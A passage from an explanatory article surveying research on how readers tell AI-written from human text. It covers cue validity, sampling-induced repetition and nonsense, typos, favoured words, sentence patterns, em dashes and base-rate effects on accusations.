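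Jakesch and colleagues did not calculate the terms of the lens model, but their regressions allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy judges lose by relying on the wrong cues. The 15 cues predict the true source with a correlation (Re) of about 0.30, which would allow an ideal judge to get about 62% of the profiles right. They predict individual verdicts with a correlation (Rs) of about 0.16. If the cues were unrelated to one another, the match between how judges use them and how well they predict the source (G) would be about 0.1, which is close to no match.

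With Re and Rs at these values, raising G to a perfect 1 would make a single judge only about two percentage points more accurate. Each verdict would still depend mostly on something other than the measured cues, perhaps chance or a personal theory of how AI writes.

Relying on the wrong cues matters more for a group than for a single judge. Averaging many people's verdicts removes most of their individual differences, and the agreement figure suggests that this would raise Rs to about 0.6. Such a group could get about 57% of profiles right if it weighted these cues perfectly, but with the weights people actually used, it would barely beat guessing, because averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares.

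These estimates probably understate how well the texts could be told apart, because the 15 cues leave out some of the most informative features. Lexical diversity, the variety of words in a profile, had a correlation of −0.20 with AI authorship but only −0.02 with the verdicts, so participants hardly responded to it. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) compared 284 features across 30 models and ten kinds of text. Many signs proposed by earlier researchers depended on the context, while measures of vocabulary richness remained informative throughout. Readers may find lexical diversity hard to use, though, because they have to notice how often words recur across a whole text.

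Haste is another possible explanation. The median verdict in the dating and freelance experiments took 14.3 seconds, about long enough to read 60 words once at an ordinary speed, so many participants can't have reread the profile or compared its details. But those who took longer were no more accurate, and the bonus didn't improve accuracy. These results don't rule out haste, because people may spend longer on profiles they find difficult, and someone who wants a bonus may still not know what to look for.

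### What lie detection suggests

Psychologists who study lying have faced the same question for decades. People distinguish lies from truths with an accuracy of about 54%, and researchers long blamed false beliefs about how liars behave. Hartwig and Bond compared this explanation with the possibility that liars simply give little away. From studies that predicted lies or verdicts from several cues, they estimated the terms of the lens model as follows:

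0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The first number is the typical correlation between verdicts and the truth, and the others are Re, Rs and G. Matching is almost perfect, so better beliefs about cues would hardly help. Accuracy is limited mainly by the 0.36, because even the best combination of cues predicts lying poorly. Hartwig and Bond therefore recommend making liars behave more differently from honest people, for example by having interviewers ask for the story in reverse order, rather than teaching people new cues.

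| Term of the lens model | Lie detection (Hartwig and Bond) | Online profiles (rough estimates from Jakesch and colleagues' regressions) |
|---|---|---|
| Re, how well cues predict the truth | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Rs, how well cues predict verdicts | 0.63 | 0.16 for single verdicts, about 0.6 for averages |
| G, how well use matches validity | 0.93 | about 0.1 |

The cues to AI authorship were about as weak as the cues to lying, and the main difference between the two tasks was in G. Rs was higher for lie detection partly because many of those studies averaged the verdicts of dozens of people on each speaker.

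Hartwig and Bond could not measure G directly, so they divided the typical accuracy by the other two terms. This assumes that judges pick up nothing valid beyond the measured cues. They relax this assumption in a footnote, and G falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. The method becomes unreliable when accuracy is close to chance. For the profile experiments, it would give a G of about 0.7, even though the table of odds ratios shows almost no match. A tiny contribution from unmeasured cues would be enough to produce this discrepancy.

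For lying, Hartwig and Bond directly compared how valid 57 cues were with how much people used them, and found a correlation of 0.59. People mostly exaggerated cues that were real but weak, and there was no cue whose direction they clearly got wrong. For the 15 profile cues, the same correlation is about 0.07, and people got the direction of four of them wrong.

Experience could explain the difference. Hartwig and Bond speculate that people develop sound intuitions about lying because they find out often enough whether someone has lied to them. Jakesch and colleagues' participants had probably read very little text they knew was AI-written, and may have relied on an idea that machines are formal and impersonal. In that case, weak cues would limit both kinds of judgement, and people judging AI text would also be using wrong cues.

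People also misread cues in more recent studies. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants saw a human text and an AI text side by side and said which was easier to read. They chose the AI text about 70% of the time, so ease of reading was a useful cue, but they tended to assume that the easier text was human-written. This tendency was weaker among participants who received feedback. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026), people often took emotion in health advice as a sign of a human author, and such cues misled them when an AI had written advice about diabetes.

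### Verdicts that no measured feature explains

Tabach's experiment on warnings about AI detection, by contrast, found a difference in verdicts without a clear difference in the measured features. All the writers could use the same chatbot for two short opinion pieces about remote work, and judges favoured the warned writers in 54% of the comparisons. The two groups overlapped heavily on vocabulary, sentence length, personal pronouns, hedging, contractions and how much of each text came straight from the chatbot. Tabach concluded that the judges were responding to something these features don't capture.

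That is possible, but the experiment had only 21 writers, 12 warned and nine unwarned, so a real difference between the groups in contractions or sentence length could easily go unnoticed. Tabach accepts that the sample is too small for statistical tests of the features, so the evidence shows only that no difference was visible.

The small number of writers also weakens the finding about the verdicts. The 1,999 comparisons reused the same 41 texts, so they measure precisely how people judged those texts but give much less information about how a warning affects writers in general. Tabach's significance test treats every comparison as independent and gives a p-value of 0.0002. If each text is counted once instead, 15 of the 23 warned texts and five of the 18 unwarned ones won more than half of their comparisons. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for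 this difference. Even this is too favourable, because all but one of the writers contributed two texts, so the texts are not independent either. Tabach acknowledges that the published p-value is probably too small and plans an analysis that allows for differences between texts and between judges.

One writer in the warned group influenced the result particularly strongly. This person never sent the chatbot a message, and judges picked their two texts as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without this writer, judges picked the warned texts as human in 52% of the remaining 1,821 comparisons, with a 95% interval from just under 50% to 54%. The result is no longer statistically significant, even if every comparison counts as independent.

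Tabach describes this writer's texts as full of contractions and personal phrasing, with sentences of varying length. Contractions and variation in sentence length were both measured, so at least part of the unexplained preference may come from familiar cues in one person's writing, which the group comparison was too small to reveal. Testing for a cue that nobody has measured would require far more writers, even if fewer judges read each text.

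## Mistakes, nonsense and repetition

Nonsense and repetition were among the few cues that participants in Jakesch and colleagues' study interpreted correctly, while grammatical mistakes misled them. All three cues depend heavily on which model wrote the text. Older models produced nonsense and repetition largely because of the method used to select their words.

### Why older models rambled or repeated themselves

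A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a separate rule picks one. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed that the obvious rule, looking for the most probable text, worked badly with GPT-2. Given the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes, the model soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university without end. Each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable, so the model gets stuck in a loop.

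Drawing tokens at random, according to their probabilities, avoids the loops but leads to nonsense. In the same unicorn story, GPT-2 wrote about "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge." This happens because tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, each very improbable, together make up a noticeable share of the total probability. If that share is 4% at every step, a passage of 192 tokens will contain about eight unsuitable ones, and each makes it harder for the model to continue sensibly.

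Developers therefore exclude improbable tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from a fixed number of the most likely tokens, often 40. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 96%, so the set grows when more words would fit.

*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) tested how these rules affect detection. University students discussed ten examples as a group, then judged whether passages were written by GPT-2 or by people. The researchers also trained a separate classifier for each rule. The table gives accuracy on 192-token passages, where guessing would give 50%.

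| Sampling rule | Students | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k (40 likeliest tokens) | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus (96% of the probability) | 77% | 81% |
| Whole vocabulary | 71% | 79% |

Students mistook text from top-k sampling for human writing most often, but the classifier recognised it most easily. Students noticed errors of meaning, such as a passage that called Atlanta the "information hub of the nation's capital". Removing improbable tokens prevents many of these errors but also makes the model overuse common words. With top-k sampling, 500 tokens accounted for about 80% of the probability at the first word, compared with at least 1,100 tokens for human writing and the other two sampling rules. A reader is unlikely to notice this in a single passage, but a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of passages can learn it.

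The students saw only 50 passages for each rule, so their results are less precise than the classifier's. Ippolito and colleagues treat nucleus sampling and the whole vocabulary as equally hard for people, despite the six-point difference. The students also mistook some human writing for AI, and those passages often contained stray fragments left over from web page formatting.

Models in 2026 no longer need such strict sampling rules. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked the default settings of 15 models released since 2023 and found that most sample from all or nearly all of the probability distribution. GPT-2 wrote gibberish at these settings, but current models stay coherent, so nonsense is now poor evidence of AI authorship.

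### What readers marked as errors

Dou, Forbes and colleagues studied these errors while GPT-3 was still new, in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021). They trained and tested crowd workers, then had ten of them mark the problems in each of 1,300 news paragraphs without knowing who had written it. Some paragraphs came from real news articles and the rest from GPT-3, two sizes of GPT-2, and Grover, a model the size of the larger GPT-2 but trained on news. The workers marked more than 41,000 passages and sorted them into ten types of error.

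| Type | What it means | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent | The text is confusing | Fell as models grew |
| Commonsense | It conflicts with how the world works | Fell as models grew |
| Encyclopedic | The reader knows that a fact is wrong | Fell as models grew |
| Grammar and usage | Words are missing, extra or wrong | GPT-3 no better than earlier models |
| Off-prompt | The text leaves or contradicts its opening | GPT-3 no better than earlier models |
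| Bad math | A sum or conversion is wrong | GPT-3 no better than earlier models |
| Redundant | The text repeats itself | Rose in larger models, lower in human text |
| Self-contradiction | The text conflicts with itself | Rose in larger models, lower in human text |
| Needs Google | The reader would have to look up a claim | Highest in human text |
| Technical jargon | The reader would need expertise | Highest in human text |

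The smallest GPT-2 model rarely contradicted itself, probably because its writing was seldom clear enough to contain a contradiction. GPT-2 repeated words and phrases, while the larger GPT-3 tended to stay on one idea and rephrase it. Readers may find this second kind of repetition harder to identify.

Sampling settings mattered as much for GPT-3 as they had for GPT-2. More random sampling made GPT-3 go off topic more and repeat itself less. When GPT-3 always chose the most likely token, it did worse than the larger GPT-2 model. But when the researchers added a penalty that made each token less likely every time it appeared, GPT-3, still choosing the most likely token, produced text with about as few marked errors as human articles.

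That result made GPT-3 look better than it was. One of the researchers checked a sample of 160 marked errors and estimated that 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text were justified, compared with 9% on human text. Since both kinds of text had similar numbers of marks, GPT-3's had roughly five times as many real errors. Readers told to look for mistakes will mark them in good writing too, so the number of suspicious passages is weak evidence of the source unless someone checks them.

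### The same mistake, opposite verdicts

People who judged GPT-3's text disagreed about what a mistake meant. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) analysed 150 of their explanations in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*. Spelling, grammar and punctuation came up in 45 of them, and style or tone in 24. Comments about form were nearly twice as common as comments about content.

Judges disagreed about whether bad grammar was a sign of a crude machine or a fallible person. One wrote that AI usually "has terrible grammer" [sic]. Another was sure a person had written a text with correct grammar because "No bot could write this". A third noticed a missing comma before "and" in a list and thought a computer "would know better". These judges had different ideas of what computers can do, and their verdicts agreed hardly more than chance would predict.

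After people judged three practice texts and learned the answers, content rose from 25% to 50% of the reasons they gave, and form fell from 47% to 33%. Their accuracy barely improved, though, so paying more attention to content was not enough to make them good judges.

### When a typo became a sign of a person

Whether mistakes suggest that a machine wrote a text depends on the human writers as much as on the model. Dou and colleagues found fewer grammatical errors in published news than in text from GPT-3 at ordinary settings. Jakesch and colleagues found more errors in people's own online profiles than in text from GPT-2 and GPT-3. In casual writing, then, errors already suggested a human writer before ChatGPT appeared.

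Training models as assistants strengthened the reversal, because chatbots rarely misspell words. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people made about twice as many spelling errors as AI agents even in casual group chats, although one small Qwen model came close to the human rate.

Judges seem to have learned, at least in part, to associate errors with human writers. Participants in the profile experiments were split over whether errors suggested an AI or a person. By 2023, people who judged questionnaire answers were citing punctuation errors as a sign of a person. People who seldom use chatbots may still associate errors with AI, but more recent evidence suggests that judges now tend to take typos as a sign of a human writer.

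The most direct recent evidence comes from *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026). The researchers asked 30 people and two older OpenAI models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, to justify choices in 60 scenarios, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others. New participants, who earned a small bonus for each correct answer, then judged whether a person or an AI had written each justification. They were right 64% of the time with davinci-002 and 71% with the newer davinci-003. The models wrote longer answers than people and rarely made typos. Judges were more likely to think a text with typos was human.

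Garcia and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the davinci-002 answers to be shorter, contain typos and resemble human examples. The rewritten answers no longer differed significantly from the human ones in length or number of typos. When another 77 people judged them, accuracy fell, to below 60% on the most personal dilemmas, though it stayed above chance. The experiment can't show how much of the fall was due to typos, because the rewriting changed several features at once.

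Typos were now about equally common in human and AI answers, so their cue validity, in the terms of the lens model, had fallen to about zero. Cue use had hardly changed. Judges still tended to label answers with typos as human, though the effect was somewhat smaller than before, with a Cohen's d of 0.41 instead of 0.58. The lower figure is the better estimate of how much typos themselves sway judges, because in the original answers a text with typos was usually human and would have had other human features as well. Some of the remaining effect may come from an informal style that goes along with typos.

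A typo alone may be a weaker sign of a human writer than this suggests. Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024) found in *Imperfectly Human* that typos made a scripted chat agent seem more human only when the agent corrected them.

### Invented facts and sources

Language models also make factual mistakes, and sometimes invent quotations or references. Readers can use these errors as a cue only if they recognise them, and an invented quotation looks just like a real one. Some of Clark and colleagues' judges took quotations as proof of a human author, and one asked, "How would a bot create random quotes?"

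In Dou and colleagues' data, false facts were much harder to spot than repetition. Readers can notice repetition from the text alone, but to notice a wrong date, for example, they have to know the right one. The researchers compared each reader's marks with the combined marks of the other nine readers of the same paragraph. A single reader found 35% of the words that the others had marked as repetitive, but only 3% of those they had marked as factually wrong. When a reader marked words as a factual error, the others had marked only 22% of those words the same way, compared with 88% for repetition.

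Claims that readers can't verify are not a sign of AI either. Readers marked such claims "needs Google" most often in human articles, because real news is full of names, dates and job titles. In Yuan and colleagues' study, specific detail sometimes led language models acting as detectors to mistake AI text for human writing.

There is only weak evidence for the expectation that knowing the subject helps people identify AI text. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, medical experts picked out the AI essay in 72% of pairs and humanities experts in 65%. The experts made only 69 decisions in all, too few to tell whether the medical experts had a large advantage or none, and familiarity with the topic made no significant difference. In Loth and colleagues' news study, people who claimed more expertise were more accurate, but that doesn't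 show that they were spotting false claims.

Neither study varied the number of false claims while keeping the rest of the text the same, as a proper test of this cue would require. Even a confirmed error would be ambiguous evidence of AI authorship, because people get facts wrong too. A reference to an article that doesn't exist is probably stronger evidence, since people seldom invent one by accident, but the reader has to search for the article to discover that it doesn't exist.

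### Adding mistakes on purpose

Typos are easy to fake. A user can ask a chatbot to include some, as Garcia and colleagues did, or run its answer through a simple program like the one in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which uses fixed rules to add typos, informal spellings and punctuation errors. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), people rated typos from a program that imitates human typing as more natural than those from a cruder program. The typos seemed less natural as their number increased.

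People have started to add typos too. Some job applicants put them in their cover letters to show that they didn't use AI, according to beSpacific's *The Typo Vibe Shift*, an excerpt from an article in The Atlantic. Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication, found in 2006 that spelling mistakes in dating profiles put people off. She now thinks a typo may suggest that the writer cares enough to write without help, as Hindi (2026) reports in *In an age of AI, do typos signal authenticity?*

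Typos quickly become a weaker cue when people ask AI to include them. In an invented example, 30% of short human texts contain a typo, compared with 3% of AI texts. If the two sources are equally common, a text with a typo is ten times as likely to be human as AI. If a quarter of the people who use AI then ask for typos at the human rate, about 10% of AI texts contain one, and the ratio drops from ten to about three. If everyone who uses AI did this, typos would be equally common in both kinds of text and would no longer help tell them apart.

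The absence of typos is weak evidence of AI writing even when nobody fakes typos. In the same example, 97% of AI texts and 70% of human texts would then have none, so an AI text is only about 1.4 times as likely as a human one to be free of typos. That ratio gets closer to one when people correct their own writing with spellcheckers or AI.

For now, many people who use AI don't disguise it. Two people who screened survey answers in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) were good at spotting those written by AI, and the researchers think this was mostly because few respondents had tried to hide their use of AI. But the experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study remained accurate even when the AI text had been paraphrased or "humanized", and they relied heavily on word choice.

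## Vocabulary, sentence patterns and punctuation

Many readers now believe they know the signs of AI writing. They mention words such as "delve" and "crucial", lists of three, the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y", tidy closing paragraphs, long dashes and heavy formatting. Most of these habits are more common in the writing of at least some models than in human writing. How strongly one of them suggests that a particular text is AI-written depends on the model, the kind of text and the share of such texts that are AI-written.

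### Favoured words

The best evidence on vocabulary comes from scientific papers, because researchers can compare huge numbers of them from before and after ChatGPT. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues examined 15.1 million abstracts in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025). They used each word's trend in 2021 and 2022 to predict how many abstracts would contain it in 2024, then looked for words that appeared in more abstracts than predicted. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many as predicted and "underscores" in nearly 14 times as many. The share of abstracts containing "crucial", a more common word, was 3.7 percentage points higher than predicted. Almost all the words that rose in 2024 were matters of style, whereas those that rose during the pandemic named things, like "remdesivir".

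Kobak and colleagues concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. The true share could be higher, because their method misses AI-assisted abstracts that contain none of the telltale words or would have contained one anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, corrected for the second problem. In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with a predicted 33%. The extra 17 points must come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, so AI had edited at least a quarter of them (17/67). Using larger sets of words, they estimated that AI had edited 68% of abstracts that month and at least part of the text in 89% of full papers.

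If AI worked on 31% of the 2024 abstracts, as Holzwarth and colleagues estimate, a rough calculation from these figures suggests that "delves" was almost 90 times as common in those abstracts as in the rest, while "these" was only about 1.8 times as common. Both words help to measure AI use across a million abstracts. A reader with one abstract can infer almost nothing from "these". "Delves" is strong evidence of AI use, but it rarely appears.

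The words AI models favour stand out more outside science. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models roughly the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, from podcasts to academic articles, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared the results with what the human author had written next. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as the human authors, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. Novelists use such words too, but GPT-4o also used them in news and television scripts, where they are a stronger cue because people seldom use them there.

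### Grammar and sentence patterns

Some of the largest differences Reinhart and colleagues found were in grammar, which readers rarely mention. GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It also used about twice as many nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". A classifier using only 66 features of this kind misclassified 4.2% of AI texts as human and 9.8% of human texts as AI. It was much less accurate on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, so these cues depend on the model and genre.

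The best-known sentence pattern is "not X but Y", along with variants such as "This is not a course. It is a journey." Boggia counted this pattern in human texts and in texts by three Claude models in *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026).

| Genre | Human, per 10,000 words | Claude, per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
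| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |

Only the differences for speeches and informal answers were statistically significant, and neither would remain so after correcting for testing seven genres. The human speeches were also at least a century old. Still, the table suggests that the pattern is a poor cue in news and a misleading one in informal answers, where people correct themselves more than the models do.

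Even in speeches, the pattern appears about once per 300 words in Claude's writing and about once per 600 words in human writing, so a single instance is weak evidence. Boggia suggests treating three or more in a short passage as a strong sign of AI. If the instances were scattered at random, about 8% of Claude's 300-word passages would contain three or more, compared with 1% of human ones.

The true difference may be larger, because the counting software makes more mistakes on human text. In an Italian version of the test, 82% of the examples it flagged in AI text were genuine, compared with 17% in human text. If the English version is similar, it greatly exaggerates how often people use the pattern. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing firm Graphite, reports that statements of what things aren't are 12 times as common in text from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as in human writing.

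The evidence for lists of three is weaker. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center analysis, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) say that models are more likely than people to list items in threes, but the figure they give is for Oxford commas, the commas before "and" in a list. These became 63% more frequent on web pages between 2023 and 2026. But a 1,000-word page already had more than three on average in early 2023, so finding a few is almost no evidence that AI wrote a page.

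There is even less evidence about tidy closing paragraphs. Reinhart and colleagues suspect, from the vocabulary of the GPT-4o models, that these models tend to write grand summary sentences. But their 66 features describe words and clauses and don't measure whether a text ends by restating itself. People also write such endings, since schools teach many of them to finish an essay that way.

### Dashes and formatting

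The em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence, has become the best-known sign of AI-written text. In May 2026, social media users accused Nike of using AI after the company put one in a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner, as Drucker (2026) reports in *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* The sentence with the dash also began "This isn't just history", another familiar cue.

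Some models did use many dashes. In the essays collected for *The Last Fingerprint*, GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words and GPT-4o used 4.1, while two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so GPT-4o's rate was unremarkable by comparison. It would stand out among the web pages in Bestvater and colleagues' early 2023 sample, which had only about 0.6 per 1,000 words. Few keyboards have a key for the em dash, so it is rarer in casual typing than in edited prose.

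Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, looked for em dashes in 69,632 papers on medRxiv, a site where health researchers post work before peer review. Before ChatGPT, 4.2% of the Discussion sections contained at least one. The share stayed near 4% through 2023, then reached 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. The share hardly changed in the acknowledgements, which authors have little reason to polish with AI. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) describes a similar rise in press releases from the US Congress.

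A rough calculation supports Czuma's warning against using the dash to judge single papers. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 68% of Discussion sections in published biomedical papers were AI-assisted in 2025. If the same was true on medRxiv, and people's own use of dashes hadn't changed, about 28% of the AI-assisted sections had a dash, compared with 4% of the others. A dash would be a useful cue, but most AI-assisted sections would not have one.

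Headers, bullet points and bold type are easier to remove. When *The Last Fingerprint* added a request for plain prose to the prompt, 11 of 12 models used none and the other used only a few. GPT-5.4 used none even without the request. Formatting can also disappear when someone pastes an answer into an email or a web form, so plain text is no evidence of a human author.

### Why tuning produces these habits

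Reinhart and colleagues compared base versions of Llama 3 with versions tuned to follow instructions. The base versions used most grammatical features about as often as people did, while the tuned versions differed more from people. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones. These results suggest that the AI style comes largely from tuning and won't disappear just because models become more capable.

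The pattern probably comes from the preference training described earlier, in which raters' small preferences add up. Boggia argues that raters favour answers that sound confident, and that dismissing one idea for a grander one sounds especially confident. This explanation is inferred from research on single words, since Boggia did not compare tuned and untuned models. A model may also have learned the pattern from advertising copy and motivational posts, which use it often.

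*The Last Fingerprint* offers a similar two-part explanation for dashes. Models are trained on a lot of Markdown, a simple way of marking up web text in which dashes and hyphens separate items. Raters who prefer tidy writing then reinforce the use of dashes. A model told to avoid formatting can still use them because they are ordinary punctuation. But tuning can also reduce dash use. A small Llama base model used a few dashes, and its tuned version used none. Developers' choices therefore seem to matter more than anything all models share.

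This helps explain why each company's models have their own habits. When Reinhart and colleagues' classifier mistook one model for another, the two were mostly from the same family, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. According to Druck, Claude makes "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often as human writers, while Gemini uses intensifiers such as "incredibly" 13 times as often. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six models fell into six distinct clusters even though the models were asked to imitate particular people. Someone who has learned to recognise ChatGPT's writing may therefore not notice that a text by Claude is AI-written.

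### What one telltale word is worth

Even a highly valid cue can mislead readers when AI text is rare. Suppose a word appears in 10% of AI texts and 0.5% of human texts, making it 20 times as common in AI text. In a collection of 10,000 texts, 100 of them AI-written, about 10 AI texts and 50 human texts will contain the word. A reader who judges all 60 texts to be AI-written will be wrong in about five of every six cases.

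Before the reader notices the word, the odds that the text is AI-written are 1 to 99. The word multiplies those odds by 20, to 20 to 99, which is a probability of 17%. Bestvater and colleagues' survey of the web provides some realistic starting points. Detection software found signs of AI in about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, 10% of all pages collected in July 2026, and over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release.

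| Share of texts written by AI | Chance that a text with the word is AI | Chance that a text without it is AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 9% |
| 33% | 91% | 31% |

The 1% may be too high, because the same software flagged about 0.5% of .edu pages in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have written them. If the true share is now 0.5%, the chance that a page with the word is AI-written falls to 9%.

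The absence of a word, like the absence of typos, is weak evidence, as the last column shows. Several different cues together can be far more convincing, but a reader can't just multiply their ratios. A person who writes "intricate" is probably also more likely than most to write "underscore", so finding both words is weaker evidence than the product of their ratios.

### How the cues wear out

Developers have changed the habits that people complain about most. *The Last Fingerprint* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes. The rate fell from 10.6 per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1 to 1.4 in GPT-5.4. By Druck's count, GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than human writers did before ChatGPT, so a dash in an article is now, if anything, a reason to think that Astra did not write it. Astra also uses the well-known signs of AI writing,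 taken together, 29% less often than people do.

Other habits of AI writing are harder to spot. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that Graphite still found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that were at least twice as common in that model's articles as in human articles on the same topics. A reader can't memorise thousands of patterns, and seeing one that is only twice as common in AI text raises a 10% chance of AI authorship to just 18%. Some patterns are also too ordinary to notice. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times, compared with 870 times in the human collection.

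Graphite gave every model the same simple prompt, but users can give other instructions. In Boggia's Italian test, a one-line instruction removed between half and nearly three-quarters of the "not X but Y" constructions. Claude Opus 4.6 almost stopped using dashes when asked to avoid formatting, but GPT-4.1 kept using some even when told not to.

Human language is changing too. Kobak and colleagues cite early evidence that people have begun to use words common in AI text when they speak, where no chatbot can have inserted them. Other people avoid these words. *Sounds Like a Machine* (Linguist in the Wild, 2026) explains this as enregisterment, a sociolinguistic term for how people start to imitate, mock or avoid a way of writing once they associate it with a particular source. *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* (Pal, 2026) describes writers who change their vocabulary, sentence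 structure and punctuation to avoid being suspected of using AI. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know whether imitation or avoidance is stronger, but they expect both to have a smaller effect than AI editing.

AI editing also blurs the two categories that judges have to choose between, because an edited text can have all the signs of AI even if a person supplied every idea. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models asked for only minimal edits to people's essays still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and added many adjectives. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that an analysis of more than 880,000 texts found that AI tools make writing styles more alike while keeping the meaning.

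The web data suggest that vocabulary has begun to weaken as a cue. In Bestvater and colleagues' samples, the frequency of 27 typical AI words rose from about 12 uses per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 28 in mid-2025. It then fell to 26 by early 2026, although the share of .com pages with signs of AI grew from 6.6% to 9.4%. Dash use was still increasing, perhaps because older models wrote many of the pages.

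Both kinds of change make the telltale word in the earlier example a weaker cue. If people come to use it in 2% of their texts and newer models use it in 4% of theirs, the word is just twice as common in AI text. Then, where a tenth of all texts are AI-written, the chance that a text containing the word is AI-written falls from 69% to 18%.

### Who gets accused

Book reviews show how readers use these cues unprompted. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. A language model scored the reviews for suspicion of AI authorship and flagged 38 of them, or 4.4%. The share was highest for books about generative AI, at 35.1%, followed by gardening books at 5.7%.

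Two of the 38 reviews made no accusation of AI use. Among the other 36, the main reason was prose style in eight and shallow content in seven. One reviewer complained of "em dashes and three point sentences". Another seven gave no reason. Seven relied mainly on evidence outside the prose, such as AI-generated pictures or an author who didn't seem to exist. Four cited poor writing, whereas the experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study took flawless grammar as a sign of AI.

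At least two of the accusations were false, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Nobody knows whether AI wrote the other books, so the study can't measure how often reviewers were wrong. Some reviewers seem to have used "AI-generated" to mean formulaic. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI when the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% when the subject was non-technical. Books about AI may contain more AI text, but human experts on AI also face more suspicion for the same perceived fault.

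There is very little evidence on whether human judges wrongly suspect second-language writers of using AI. One Amazon reviewer thought a book was "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language". This shows that a reader can confuse the three, but a single review can't establish a bias. A proper test would give judges texts written without AI by native and non-native writers and compare the false positive rates for the two groups.

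The vocabulary data suggest that words typical of AI would not create such a bias by themselves. Before 2023, these words were less common in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers than in papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025 they were about equally common in both groups, and Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that AI had helped with 72% of papers in the first group and 37% in the second. A reader who notices these words in a paper from South Korea may correctly infer that AI was involved but wrongly assume that it did more than polish the author's English. Kobak and colleagues add that native speakers may use AI just as often but be better at removing its unnatural words, which would make non-native writers more likely to be suspected for the same behaviour.

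There is direct evidence of bias in detection software. *The Last Fingerprint* cites a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. Detectors have changed a lot since then. When Yuan and colleagues used 15 language models as detectors, those from 2024 and 2025 often flagged human texts as AI, while most of the 2026 models rarely did. Their test did not compare native and non-native writers, so it can't show whether the bias remains.

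## Personal detail, tone and whether the reader likes the text

Readers often rely on impressions that are vaguer than a suspicious word or dash when they judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. They may find the text warm, sense that its writer has lived through something, or enjoy reading it. Enjoyment in particular has a large effect on their judgments and can lead them to the wrong answer.

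### Why warmth and detail seem human

Anecdotes and expressions of sympathy suggest a human writer, because most people don't think machines have experiences or feelings. According to dpa, Deena Skolnick Weisberg, a psychologist at Villanova University, thinks this leads people to underestimate AI, because they assume that creative writing requires emotional understanding and life experience.

A convincing personal story is not a useful sign that a human wrote the text, because a writer can tell one without having lived it. Novelists make up such stories all the time, and language models learn from huge numbers of them. This is why family stories and the first person didn't help readers tell which of Jakesch and colleagues' profiles were written by AI.

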